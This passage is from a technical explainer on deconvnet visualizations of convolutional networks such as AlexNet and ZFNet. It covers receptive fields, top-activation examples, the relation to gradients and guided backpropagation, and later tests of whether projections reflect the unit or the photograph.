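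"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also stresses that projections are not samples from the model. A generative model defines a probability distribution over images, and sampling from it produces new images that are likely under that distribution. AlexNet only assigns a probability to each label for a given image. A projection involves no random draw, so the same photograph and unit always give the same picture. If the picture contains a plausible dog's face, much of that plausibility comes from a real dog in the photograph, whose outlines set the switches, so the picture is not evidence that the network could produce a dog's face without a photograph.

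Springenberg and colleagues point out that the deconvnet does not directly show what a unit has learned, because it relies on switches from a particular image. Their own network had no pooling layers, so they could project units in its first three layers without an input image and get one fixed picture per filter. This failed in higher layers, which they attributed to those units being more invariant, so that no single pattern represents everything that excites them.

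### One activation at a time

Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge the general limitation that a projection shows a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer. This is serious because a network's decision depends on many units together.

Adding up many single projections does not remove this limitation. Suppose the worked example has another second-layer unit with weights (0, 1, −1) and activation 1. Its own projection is (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0), and adding this to the first unit's projection gives (0, 2, −2, 1, 3, −4, 0). Projecting both activations together gives a different result. Their signals add up to (2, −1, 3) before unpooling, the ReLU removes the −1, and the projection is (0, 2, −2, 0, 3, −3, 0). Pixel 4 is now 0 because the first unit's negative signal outweighed the second unit's positive one.

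In the 2011 model by Zeiler and colleagues, the reconstructions from individual activations added up to the reconstruction from all of them together, because every step was linear once the switches were fixed. The ReLU on the downward path removes this property. To picture a whole layer, a researcher has to project all its activations at once, and then cannot tell which unit produced which part of the image.

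### How large a patch a unit can cover

A projection can reach only the pixels that influence the unit through some chain of connections. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) defines the unit's receptive field as this set of pixels. Its size depends only on the widths and strides of the filters and pooling windows, so anyone can compute it without running the network. If neighbouring units in one layer have receptive fields of width R whose starting points are d pixels apart, an operation of width k and stride s produces:

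R_new = R + (k − 1) × d

d_new = d × s

In a window of width k, the first and last inputs are k − 1 steps of d pixels apart, and each input covers R pixels. The calculation starts from a single pixel, with R = 1 and d = 1.

*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) lists AlexNet's filter and pooling sizes. The first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide with a stride of 4, so R = 11 and d = 4. The pooling windows are 3 wide with a stride of 2, which gives R = 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 and d = 8. The second-layer filters are 5 wide, so a layer-2 unit covers a square 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide.

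ZFNet's first filters are 7 pixels wide with a stride of 2, so each activation's receptive field is R = 7 pixels wide and neighboring activations are d = 2 pixels apart. Pooling over 3 × 3 regions with a stride of 2 increases these to R = 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 and d = 4. The second layer's filters are 5 wide, so its receptive fields are 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 pixels wide. The same rule applies to the higher layers.

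| After this operation | AlexNet width | AlexNet spacing | ZFNet width | ZFNet spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 filters | 11 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Layer 1 pooling | 19 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Layer 2 filters | 51 | 8 | 27 | 8 |
| Layer 2 pooling | 67 | 16 | 43 | 16 |
| Layer 3 filters | 99 | 16 | 75 | 16 |
| Layer 4 filters | 131 | 16 | 107 | 16 |
| Layer 5 filters | 163 | 16 | 139 | 16 |

Published receptive field widths differ slightly. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) gives 47 pixels for the second layer of its version of AlexNet. In that version, the width grows from 11 to 15 pixels at the first pooling step, which corresponds to pooling windows two positions wide. With AlexNet's three-position windows, the second-layer width is 51 pixels.

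Layer-2 units are spaced 8 pixels apart in both networks, because ZFNet also uses a stride of 2 in its second layer. Each unit's patch covers 51 × 51 = 2,601 pixels in AlexNet and 27 × 27 = 729 in ZFNet. When Zeiler and Fergus show layer-2 projections from the two networks side by side, the AlexNet pictures can therefore cover about three and a half times as much of the photograph.

These widths are upper limits. A projection that starts from a pooled layer-2 activation in AlexNet follows one switch to a single position, so it covers at most 51 by 51 pixels, although the pooled unit's receptive field is 67 by 67. Rectification can shrink the visible part further by removing signals on the way down.

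## What the projections showed, layer by layer

### Nine projections for each feature map

To describe a whole feature map instead of a single unit, Zeiler and Fergus ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the trained ZFNet and took the map's nine strongest activations. They projected each one separately and placed the projections beside the image patches that had produced them. Their main figure shows the results for a random subset of the maps in layers 2 to 5. A layer-5 map has 13 × 13 = 169 units, so the figure shows nine of the map's roughly 8.45 million activations across the validation images.

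A feature map's single strongest activation can have several explanations. If it comes from a brown dog facing left, the map might be responding to brown fur, a left-facing head or just a dog's face. If the other eight of the top nine activations come from black and white dogs facing both ways, colour and direction are ruled out. The nine examples therefore show some of the variation across which a map still responds, including separate poses that the curvature method would miss.

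The nine projections vary less than the nine patches. A patch contains everything in the unit's receptive field, while a projection stays grey wherever the map's weights send no signal. Zeiler and Fergus say the projections vary less because they contain only the discriminant structure in each patch.

Some of the likeness is built into the method, however. Because layers 3 and 4 have no switches, the signal from a layer-5 unit passes down through three sets of fixed filters before the photograph can affect it. It reaches layer 2's pooled maps as the same pattern every time, covering 7 by 7 positions across 256 maps. Only its strength, its location and any cropping at the border vary. Below that, a layer-2 switch can move a signal by up to 8 pixels from the centre of its window, and a layer-1 switch by up to 2. The nine projections are thus roughly one template whose parts shift by up to 10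 pixels in each direction to match the edges in each photograph. They would look somewhat alike even if the photographs had nothing in common. Mahendran and Vedaldi later tested a separate question, whether projections depend much on the chosen unit.

### From corners to keyboards

Zeiler and Fergus found a hierarchy of patterns, and Zeiler described a similar one in his thesis.

| Layer | Patch width in ZFNet | Patterns in ZFNet | Other examples in the thesis |
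|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 pixels | corners and other combinations of edges and colours | none |
| 3 | 75 pixels | textures, such as mesh and text | grilles |
| 4 | 107 pixels | dog faces, birds' legs | children's faces, noses and tongues of bears and koalas |
| 5 | 139 pixels | whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs | eyes and noses of cats, dogs and similar animals |

The patterns grow larger in higher layers partly because each unit in the lower layers covers only a small part of the image. A layer-2 unit covers a region 27 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, which is too small for most whole objects. This limit does not explain why the patterns also become more specific to particular classes. A layer-4 unit could have responded to a larger patch of mesh, but training on labelled images produced units that respond to birds' legs.

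The training images also influence which objects appear. The classes include 120 dog breeds, and about 6,000 of the validation images are of dogs, so dogs unsurprisingly appear in both of the top convolutional layers. In the layer-4 dog faces, the eyes and noses stand out, which Zeiler and Fergus describe as an exaggeration of the discriminative parts. But a projection shows only what activates the map, not whether eyes and noses help the network tell one breed from another.

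The network in Zeiler's thesis still had AlexNet's first-layer filter size and stride, along with more maps in layers 3 to 5, so the hierarchy doesn't seem to depend on the ZFNet redesign. But the two descriptions may not be fully independent. They give the same row and column for a mesh map, and likewise for a keyboard map, which would be unlikely if they showed random subsets of maps from two different networks.

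### The map that responds to grass

The nine patches for one layer-5 map show different foreground objects and appear to have little in common. The projections show the grass behind the objects, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the map responds to the grass. Someone with only the patches would probably look for a shared object, find none and decide that the map responds to nothing in particular.

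The example also conflicts with a remark in Zeiler's thesis that projections from the upper layers reconstruct little of the background because it is irrelevant to predicting the class. Grass is relevant, since a photograph of a lawn is more likely to contain a sheepdog than a keyboard. Training a network only to get labels right favors the use of such clues.

The claim that this map responds to grass still rests on visual judgement. Nine grassy patches would also fit a map that responds to green, fine upright strokes or daylight. Recolouring the grass would distinguish a response to green from a response to strokes, and covering the grass while leaving the object in place would show how much the map depends on that part of the image. Zeiler and Fergus report neither test for this map, so "grass" remains a plausible hypothesis.

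### How the features developed during training

Zeiler and Fergus also used projections to follow the network's training. They randomly selected maps in each layer and projected each map's strongest activation across all training images after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs (passes through the training images). The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Training lasted 70 epochs and took about 12 days on one GPU, so reaching epoch 40 took about a week.

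Zeiler and Fergus concluded that convolutional networks must train until they have fully converged. When someone uses the projections to diagnose a design, an unclear layer-5 projection at epoch 10 might only mean that training is unfinished. Faults in the first and second layers should be visible much sooner.

The timing of the upper layers' development is less certain than the general order in which the layers developed. The figure has no snapshots between epochs 40 and 64, so it can't show that the change had happened by epoch 50. It shows only the strongest activation for each feature map, so the picture jumps whenever a different photograph produces that activation, which may take only a small change in the weights. Zeiler and Fergus also lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped falling. A lower rate makes filters change more slowly, so some of the apparent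 settling may reflect the training schedule.

### Shifting, enlarging and rotating images

The claim that higher layers are more invariant can be tested without projections. In the November 2013 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five images: a lawn mower, a Shih Tzu, an African crocodile, an African grey parrot and an entertainment centre. The plots in Zeiler's thesis cover vertical shifts of up to 60 pixels in each direction, enlargement of up to 1.8 times and rotation through almost a full circle.

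For each change, they compared the features h of the original image with the features h′ of the altered one:

d = √(Σ_k (h_k − h′_k)²)

They measured this distance in layer 1 and in layer 7, the last hidden layer, and also recorded the probability of the correct label. Small changes to the image had a large effect in layer 1. The effect was smaller in layer 7, where the distance grew roughly in proportion to the shift or enlargement. The probability of the correct label was stable under shifts and enlargement but generally not under rotation, except for the entertainment centre, which has rotational symmetry.

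The layer-1 result partly reflects how the distance is calculated. ZFNet's first layer has a stride of 2, so moving an image by 2 pixels moves nearly every response by one position. The map then holds almost the same values in different places. Because the formula compares maps position by position, a large distance in layer 1 does not mean that the network has lost the pattern.

Pooling makes later layers less sensitive to such movement, but training probably contributes too. Zeiler and Fergus trained on 224-pixel crops from 256-pixel images, including crops from opposite corners, which shift the image by 32 pixels. They also used mirror images but do not mention rotated ones. The five-image test cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data. It also measures whole layers, so the only evidence that a particular map is invariant is its nine examples.

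### How far the strongest examples can be trusted

Researchers still describe units by their strongest examples. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites Zeiler and Fergus for this practice. The main weakness of the practice is that a unit's strongest responses may not represent its ordinary ones. Nine images out of 50,000 are only 0.018% of the set, and a feature map that responds most strongly to grass might respond moderately to fur or foliage in thousands of others.

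Later work on vision networks suggests that this happens often. The appendix to *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) shows images sampled from different parts of the activation range for the most interpretable neurons in two networks. Short descriptions of the neurons fit the top 0.1% of images well, but images in the top 1% and 5% show quite different concepts. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect.

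Weaker activations still carry some meaning, though. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied features of a language model by trying to pick out the one text among five that did not activate a feature. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the other four texts came from the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. The task was harder with weak activations, but accuracy remained above chance.

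Nine examples may also be too few to reveal that a unit responds to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons* (2025) ranks neurons by how mixed their top patches are. The ranking based on 10 patches had a correlation of only 0.21 with the ranking based on 50. Even the ranking based on 40 had a correlation of 0.42 with it, so the measure itself is rather unstable.

Strong examples also cannot show that a description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a neuron that is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The three active images fit "animal" as well as "pet", and only the inactive ones rule out "animal". For the grass map, the equivalent would be photographs of green walls or dry hay that leave it inactive, but the top-nine display includes only the images that activate a map most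 strongly.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much such counterexamples help. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a vision model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. They showed a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the images that most strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked, and asked it to choose which of two new images activated the feature more. The two images had similar overall representations in the vision model but activated the feature very differently.

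Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With only the strongest examples, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 61.0% to 74.7% of the time, depending on the vision model and the set of images. Adding examples with low activation raised the range to 67.9% to 76.9%. On photographs of North American birds, accuracy with the vision model DINOv3 rose from 66.3% to 73.0%.

Even strong and weak examples together left some ambiguity. One feature seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to the bird being in flight. Gu and colleagues strengthened the feature inside the vision model and reconstructed the image, and the tail became whiter. Adding such reconstructions to the examples improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 1.8 percentage points. These tests used different networks, and marked photographs instead of deconvnet projections,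 so the percentages don't transfer to ZFNet. But the grass map is ambiguous in the same way, because colour and texture occur together in all of its examples.

Zeiler and Fergus chose the displayed maps at random, which guards against showing only the clearest ones. But they picked the examples in their text by eye and did not count how many of the displayed maps had a recognizable theme. A later experiment gives reason to be careful with such impressions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, analysed responses from 377 people who saw nine highly activating images per feature, along with heatmaps and a synthetic image. Some participants described the feature and rated their confidence, while others clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. Of the six models tested, DINOv2 received the highest average confidence, 3.68 out of 5, but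 the lowest clicking score, 71, against 86 for the best model and 50 for chance.

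## How the projection differs from a gradient

The deconvnet's downward pass is almost the same calculation as backpropagation. In training, backpropagation starts from the loss, but it can also start from one unit's activation and continue down to the image. The resulting gradient has one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the activation changes when that value changes very slightly.

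In December 2013, Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford compared the two calculations in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They used gradients to make saliency maps, which show how sensitive a class's score is to each pixel. To make one, they computed the gradient of the score before the softmax, dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, the gradient would equal the weights. Because a real network is not linear, the gradient instead gives the weights of the best linear approximation near a given photograph.

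### Convolution and pooling layers

Simonyan and colleagues compared the calculations one type of layer at a time. At a convolutional layer, the two formulas are:

gradient: ∂f/∂X_n = ∂f/∂X_n+1 ∗ K̂_n

deconvnet: R_n = R_n+1 ∗ K̂_n

Here f is the chosen unit's activation, X_n is the input to layer n, R_n is the deconvnet's signal at the same place, and K̂_n is the layer's filter, flipped. The flip follows from the chain rule. In the seven-pixel example, the first-layer filter is (1, −1), so pixel 3 enters the second response with weight −1 and the third with weight 1. The slope at pixel 3 is therefore the slope at the third response minus the slope at the second. Repeating this for every pixel convolves the slopes with the flipped filter, as the deconvnet does with its signal. Neither calculation includes the biases, because adding a constant to a response does not change its slope.

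At a max-pooling layer, a slight change to the largest value in a window changes the output by the same amount, while a slight change to any other value has no effect. Backpropagation therefore sends the whole gradient to the position of the maximum, which the switch records. If one value is the maximum of two overlapping windows, the chain rule adds the two gradients, just as the unpooling formula adds the two signals.

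### ReLU layers

The calculations differ at the ReLU, which has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Backpropagation keeps a signal only where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvnet ignores that input and keeps a signal only if the signal itself is positive:

gradient: R_n = R_n+1 where X_n > 0, and 0 elsewhere

deconvnet: R_n = R_n+1 where R_n+1 > 0, and 0 elsewhere

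Backpropagation normally starts from 1, but here it starts from the example's activation of 2 so that the results are comparable. After unpooling, both methods have the signal (0, 2, 0, −2, 4, 0). The first-layer responses were (−2, 3, −2, 1, −1, −3), which are positive only at positions 2 and 4, so the gradient rule keeps the 2 and the −2 and removes the 4. Passing (0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 0) back through the filter gives (0, 2, −2, −2, 2, 0, 0), whereas the deconvnet gave (0, 2, −2, 0, 4, −4, 0).

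Small changes to the input confirm the gradient. Raising pixel 4 from 2 to 2.1 lowers the activation from 2 to 1.9, and raising pixel 5 from 1 to 1.1 increases it to 2.1. Raising pixel 6 from 2 to 2.1 leaves it unchanged. The slopes at these pixels are −1, 1 and 0, or −2, 2 and 0 after doubling. The deconvnet's values at the same pixels are 0, 4 and −4, which do not correctly describe the effects of small changes.

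The projection's values indicate how a larger change to a pixel could affect the activation. Lowering pixel 6 from 2 to 0.5 makes the brightness fall between pixels 5 and 6, which activates the first-layer unit there and raises the activation from 2 to 3. The gradient at pixel 6 is 0 because a very small change to that pixel cannot activate the unit.

The gradient also distinguishes inputs that the deconvnet cannot. Apart from contrast, the deconvnet produced the same picture for the original input and for the second input from the earlier example, (0, 9, 0, 6, 5, 0, 0). The gradient with a starting value of 1 is (0, 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0) for the original input and (0, 1, −1, −1, 3, −2, 0) for the second, because the fall between pixels 5 and 6 now contributes to the activation. Gradients of several units also add up to the gradient of their sum, because the forward pass alone determines which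 signals the ReLU blocks. In the deconvnet, the choice of unit also affects which signals are blocked, so separate projections do not add up to a joint one.

Simonyan and colleagues overstated the relationship when they concluded that gradient methods generalize the deconvnet because gradients can start from any layer, including the fully connected ones. Neither method's ReLU rule is a special case of the other's, and the deconvnet's rules also work in fully connected layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi later used them to project units from AlexNet's last layer.

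### Zeiler and Fergus's response

The November 2013 version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper does not compare their procedure with backpropagation. In the 2014 conference version, they acknowledge that it is "similar to backpropping a single strong activation", except that they apply the ReLU independently of the forward pass and skip contrast normalization. Normalization has little effect on the pictures, so the important difference is how they apply the ReLU.

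The alternative that Zeiler and Fergus rejected in their footnote is the ReLU rule that the gradient uses. Apart from the normalization, they had therefore already tried the gradient and judged its pictures less clear. They did not print those pictures or report how many they compared.

Zeiler and Fergus say they rectify the signal because a reconstructed feature map should not be negative. This reason depends on treating the signal as a reconstruction. In the worked example, the first-layer map after its ReLU is (0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 0), while the deconvnet's rectified signal is (0, 2, 0, 0, 4, 0). The signal is a poor reconstruction because its largest value falls where the real map is zero. The gradient's −2 is also correct, because the response at that position lowers the activation.

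### Guided backpropagation

In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rules in guided backpropagation, which blocks a signal if it is negative or if the unit it reaches was inactive in the forward pass. They chose the name because the sign of the signal from above adds guidance to ordinary backpropagation. The table shows how the three rules treat the example, where X is the ReLU's forward input and R is the signal from above.

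| Rule | Keeps the signal if | Signal after the ReLU | Result in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | X > 0 | (0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −2, −2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | R > 0 | (0, 2, 0, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 2, −2, 0, 4, −4, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | X > 0 and R > 0 | (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Guided backpropagation removes the deconvnet's false mark at pixels 5 and 6, but it also loses the gradient's evidence that the fall in brightness at pixels 4 and 5 reduces the activation. It keeps only the one fall in brightness that was present in the input and increased the activation. That fall contributes 3 to an activation of only 2, but the picture does not show that something else in the input lowered the total.

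*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) expresses both modified rules as tests on a product. If a is a unit's activation after the ReLU, guided backpropagation keeps the signal R when a × R > 0. The deconvnet keeps it when (a + ε) × R > 0, where ε is a tiny positive number, so it treats every inactive unit as if it were slightly active. In the example, a × R is 6, −2 and 0 for the three pooled responses. These values are the responses' contributions to the activation (3, −1 and 0) multiplied by the starting value of 2, so guided backpropagation keeps only the response that contributed positively. In deeper networks, the products match the contributions less closely because the signal reaching a lower layer has already lost its negative parts higher up.

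For the second input, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet give identical pictures because every positive signal reaches an active unit. Their pictures should therefore be most alike for images that strongly activate a unit, like those Zeiler and Fergus displayed.

Researchers still use guided backpropagation. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to heart recordings to estimate how relevant each part of the signal is to a classifier's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet as adding a sign test to ordinary backpropagation, but the deconvnet's sign test replaces the forward test.

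### A network without max pooling

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation for a network with no max pooling. It had 12 convolutional layers and used strides greater than 1 to shrink its feature maps. It had about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet, and its top-1 error on the ImageNet validation images was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%.

"Striving for Simplicity" compared images produced by the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation by eye. The researchers replaced the network's strides with two-by-two max pooling after training to give the deconvnet switches. With each method, they projected the largest activation in the last convolutional layer and, separately, the largest in the layer just before the softmax. The deconvnet failed completely without switches, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them.

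Their suspicion that adding pooling after training put the deconvnet at a disadvantage is plausible. A stride of 2 always keeps the response at a fixed position, whereas max pooling keeps the largest of four neighbouring responses. The later layers therefore receive systematically larger values than they did in training, which could affect both the activations and the switches.

As a control, they used CaffeNet, an AlexNet-like network trained with max pooling from the start, and projected the largest activation in its last layer for four photographs. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures than the deconvnet, so its advantage does not depend on pooling added after training. But they did not report the CaffeNet test without switches, so it doesn't show how much the deconvnet needs them in networks like those Zeiler and Fergus studied.

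### How switches substitute for the forward test

Springenberg and colleagues suggested that the pattern of active and inactive units takes the place of the switches in guided backpropagation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* why switches can also take the place of that pattern. After a ReLU, the largest value in a pooling window is positive unless every response in the window was zero or negative, so a switch usually points to an active unit. Unpooling sends the signal to that unit and puts zeros elsewhere in the window, which blocks much of the signal that the forward test, omitted in the deconvnet, would have blocked.

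The more often a window has no active unit, the less closely the switches match the forward test. If each response were independently positive or negative with equal probability, 1 in 16 two-by-two windows and 1 in 512 three-by-three windows would have no active unit. Such windows are probably more common in practice, because neighbouring responses are similar and trained filters are inactive over much of an image. The last pair in the worked example, −1 and −3, is one of these windows, and it produces the deconvnet's false mark.

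Nie and colleagues tested the explanation on a small network with 256 random filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, and one fully connected layer. For a photograph of a cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable picture, while the deconvnet and the gradient produced noise. When they added max pooling and changed nothing else, the deconvnet's picture became recognizable too, and the other two hardly changed. Because only the pooling differed, this is cleaner evidence for the role of switches than the all-convolutional experiment, although the network is far simpler than AlexNet.

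The substitution is also incomplete in AlexNet and ZFNet because layers 3 and 4 have no switches. At those layers, the gradient and guided backpropagation still block signals at inactive units, but the deconvnet does not. In general, according to Grün and colleagues, backpropagation blocks signals based on information from the lower layers and the image, whereas the deconvnet uses information from the higher layers.

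### Sharp outlines and correct locations

In AlexNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that gradients were well localized on the object but lacked structure, while deconvnet pictures reproduced edges and shapes but spread over more of the image. Combining the two ReLU rules gave both structure and localization. Without switches, the combined rule gave an arguably crisper picture than the ordinary deconvnet with switches, as one would expect if the forward test can replace them.

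Their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than those Zeiler and Fergus had published. They suspected that the difference came from Zeiler and Fergus's custom version of AlexNet, but could not get a copy to check. Later comparisons may therefore underestimate how clear the method's pictures were on the network it was designed for.

The gradient lacks structure partly because of the network itself. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs after replacing a 10-by-10-pixel corner of every training image with random noise. The corner contained no information about the label, yet the gradient there was not zero. They called such maps untruthful. But a gradient accurately measures local sensitivity even when its map looks noisy, so the result is better read as showing that the trained network still responds to pixels that cannot help it classify the image.

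Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, evaluated explanations by measurement rather than by eye. They trained a network to answer questions, such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of, about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. For correctly answered questions about a single object, they measured the share of each heatmap's total intensity that fell on that object.

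| Method | All objects | Objects over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The average object covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a uniformly bright picture would score about 0.03. The deconvnet scores higher than that, but far below the gradient and guided backpropagation. Although guided backpropagation produces sharper images, the gradient overtakes it in localization on large objects.

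However, the deconvnet's score is not a fair estimate for AlexNet. Arras and colleagues used an image network with four convolutional layers and no max pooling, so the deconvnet had neither switches nor the forward test. They also applied the deconvnet's rule only in the convolutional layers, because using it throughout the network brought the score close to zero.

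## Whether the picture reflects the unit or the image

A projection depends on the chosen unit, whose weights shape the downward signal, and on the photograph, which sets the switches that route that signal. Zeiler and Fergus used projections to describe feature maps. This works only if a different unit would have produced a noticeably different picture from the same photograph.

### The grey-square check

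Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections on three test images, labelled "Pomeranian", "car wheel" and "Afghan hound". For each image, they found the layer-5 map with the strongest response and projected it down to pixels. They then slid a grey square across the image and added up the map's responses at each position. The total dropped sharply when the square covered the region visible in the projection, which for the Pomeranian was the dog's face.

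They concluded that the projection "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that the check validated their other pictures too. The check does support the projection's location, but a plain crop of the photograph from the same place would also pass, as would another unit's projection that happened to fall there. It therefore does not show whether the eyes, fur and outlines in the picture come from the unit's weights or from the photograph. It also covered only three maps, all in layer 5, which is weak evidence for pictures from layers 2 to 5.

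In two of the three images, the strongest feature map responded to a different region from the one that most affected the network's decision. In the car-wheel image, the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct label was most sensitive to the wheel. In the Afghan hound image, the map responded to faces, while the label depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this difference to the classifier's use of many feature maps.

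Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) also tested location, on a much larger scale, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They projected the score of the predicted class for 5,040 images from each of three collections and ranked small squares of each image by their brightness in the projection. They then replaced the top 100 squares, about 16% of the image, with random pixels, one square at a time. The class score fell significantly faster than when they replaced squares in random order. It fell faster still when they ranked the squares by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the whole score among the pixels. However, random order is a weak baseline. A picture that outlined every object in the photograph would probably beat it without using any information about the predicted class.

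### Eight reversed networks

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the two influences by writing the picture as a function φ†(e, r), where e specifies the chosen unit and r is the information stored during the forward pass. For the deconvnet, r contains only the switches. For the gradient, it also contains the ReLU masks, which record which units were active.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's eight reversed networks combine three binary choices: whether to unpool with switches or to the centre of each window, whether to apply the forward masks, and whether to rectify the downward signal. The table shows what each combination retains from the photograph. Arras and colleagues point out that Mahendran and Vedaldi reinvented guided backpropagation under another name.

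| ReLU rule on the way down | Stored information with switches | Stored information without switches | Object edges visible with switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mask and backward ReLU (guided backpropagation) | switches and masks | masks | yes |
| Backward ReLU only (deconvnet) | switches | none | yes |
| Forward mask only (gradient) | switches and masks | masks | no |
| Neither | switches | none | no |

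Mahendran and Vedaldi ranked the masks second for sharpness, behind the backward ReLU and ahead of the switches. The low rank of the switches is mostly compatible with the deconvnet's failure without them in the test by Springenberg and colleagues. As the table shows, the switch-free picture that Mahendran and Vedaldi singled out as clearly recognizable came from guided backpropagation, which still had the masks. A deconvnet without switches has no stored information about the image, so it cannot reproduce the outlines of a particular photograph. When Samek and colleagues applied one to a network without pooling that classified handwritten digits, it gave the same picture for every image of a digit, even when the digit was slightly rotated.

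The backward ReLU therefore makes the picture crisp by keeping the downward signal positive, like the feature maps it passes through, while the switches supply the photograph's layout. Mahendran and Vedaldi identify the network in this comparison as AlexNet in their text but as VGG-16, a deeper network with 16 layers of weights, in the figure caption. Both networks use max pooling, so the explanation holds for either.

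Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much the stored information reveals about a photograph. They adapted a method from *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, in which Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to rebuild photographs from the values in one layer of AlexNet. They gave such a network the switches, the masks or both as extra input. Its error was 36% lower with switches than with masks. With both, it was 46% lower than with masks alone and 15% lower than with switches alone. Switches thus contain more information about the photograph than masks do, even though they contribute less to the sharpness of a projection.

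### The same photograph with a different unit

The most direct test of what a projection shows is to keep the photograph and change the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored the switches and masks. They then ran the downward pass separately from the most active unit, another unit picked at random from those that gave a non-blank picture, and a random positive mixture of all the units. They did this for the last pooling layer and for the final layer, just before the softmax. The pictures barely differed, particularly those from the final layer.

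The earlier seven-pixel example shows how this can happen. Its switches point to positions 2, 4 and 5, so any projection contains at most three marks, at pixels 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Starting from 1, the unit with weights (1, −1, 2) gives (0, 1, −1, 0, 2, −2, 0). A unit with weights (2, −1, 1) gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 1, −1, 0), the same marks at different strengths. A unit with weights (−1, 1, −2) gives only the middle mark, (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0), so in this small network the choice of unit can still change the picture completely. AlexNet has dozens of filters at every position, so almost any unit the researcher picks will have a positive weight for some filter that fits a given edge, and the edge will appear in its projection.

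Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the stored switches and masks to phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength, called its amplitude, and a position, called its phase. An image with random amplitudes but the original phases still has recognizable outlines. Switches and masks likewise record where filters responded but not how strongly. A downward pass that starts from random positive numbers can therefore reproduce the outlines of the house.

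Mahendran and Vedaldi also examined why a projection appears to focus on one part of the photograph. Using guided backpropagation on VGG-16, they raised the values in a picture to the power 0.1, which turns 0.001 into about 0.5. Faint marks then appeared well outside the bright centre, across the unit's much larger receptive field. They also ran the downward pass without any stored information, using both trained and random filters. The signal faded towards the sides in both cases, so they attributed the fading to the architecture rather than to the weights or the photograph. Central pixels connect to the unit by more routes than outer ones do. With three layers of filters three positions wide, for example, the middle pixel has seven routes and each outermost pixel has one.

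This also weakens the grey-square check. Some of the agreement between a projection and the region that excites a map would occur even with random weights, because both depend on where the active unit is. A fairer test would compare the projection with a plain blob centred on the unit's receptive field.

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a similar comparison for whole objects. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-marked outlines, they projected the most active unit of AlexNet's final layer and gave the result to GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background using a rough hint. GrabCut classified 75.9% of pixels correctly with deconvnet projections, compared with 79.0% when given the same blob as a hint for every image. The overlap between the predicted and true objects, as a share of their combined area, was 48.3% with the deconvnet and 46.3% with the blob. Gradients did better than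 either on both measures, at 82.8% and 57.1%. The deconvnet therefore gives little useful information about where the object is when it projects from such a deep unit. It did better in the test by Samek and colleagues, but their random baseline did not favour the centre of the image, where photographers usually place objects.

Overall, they concluded that reversed networks "provide poor direct characterizations of neurons, particularly of deep ones". None of these tests used the custom network that Zeiler and Fergus had visualized. The unit-swapping test also has no numerical measure of similarity, so it is unclear how large a difference "barely" could describe.

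### Partial recovery of the input

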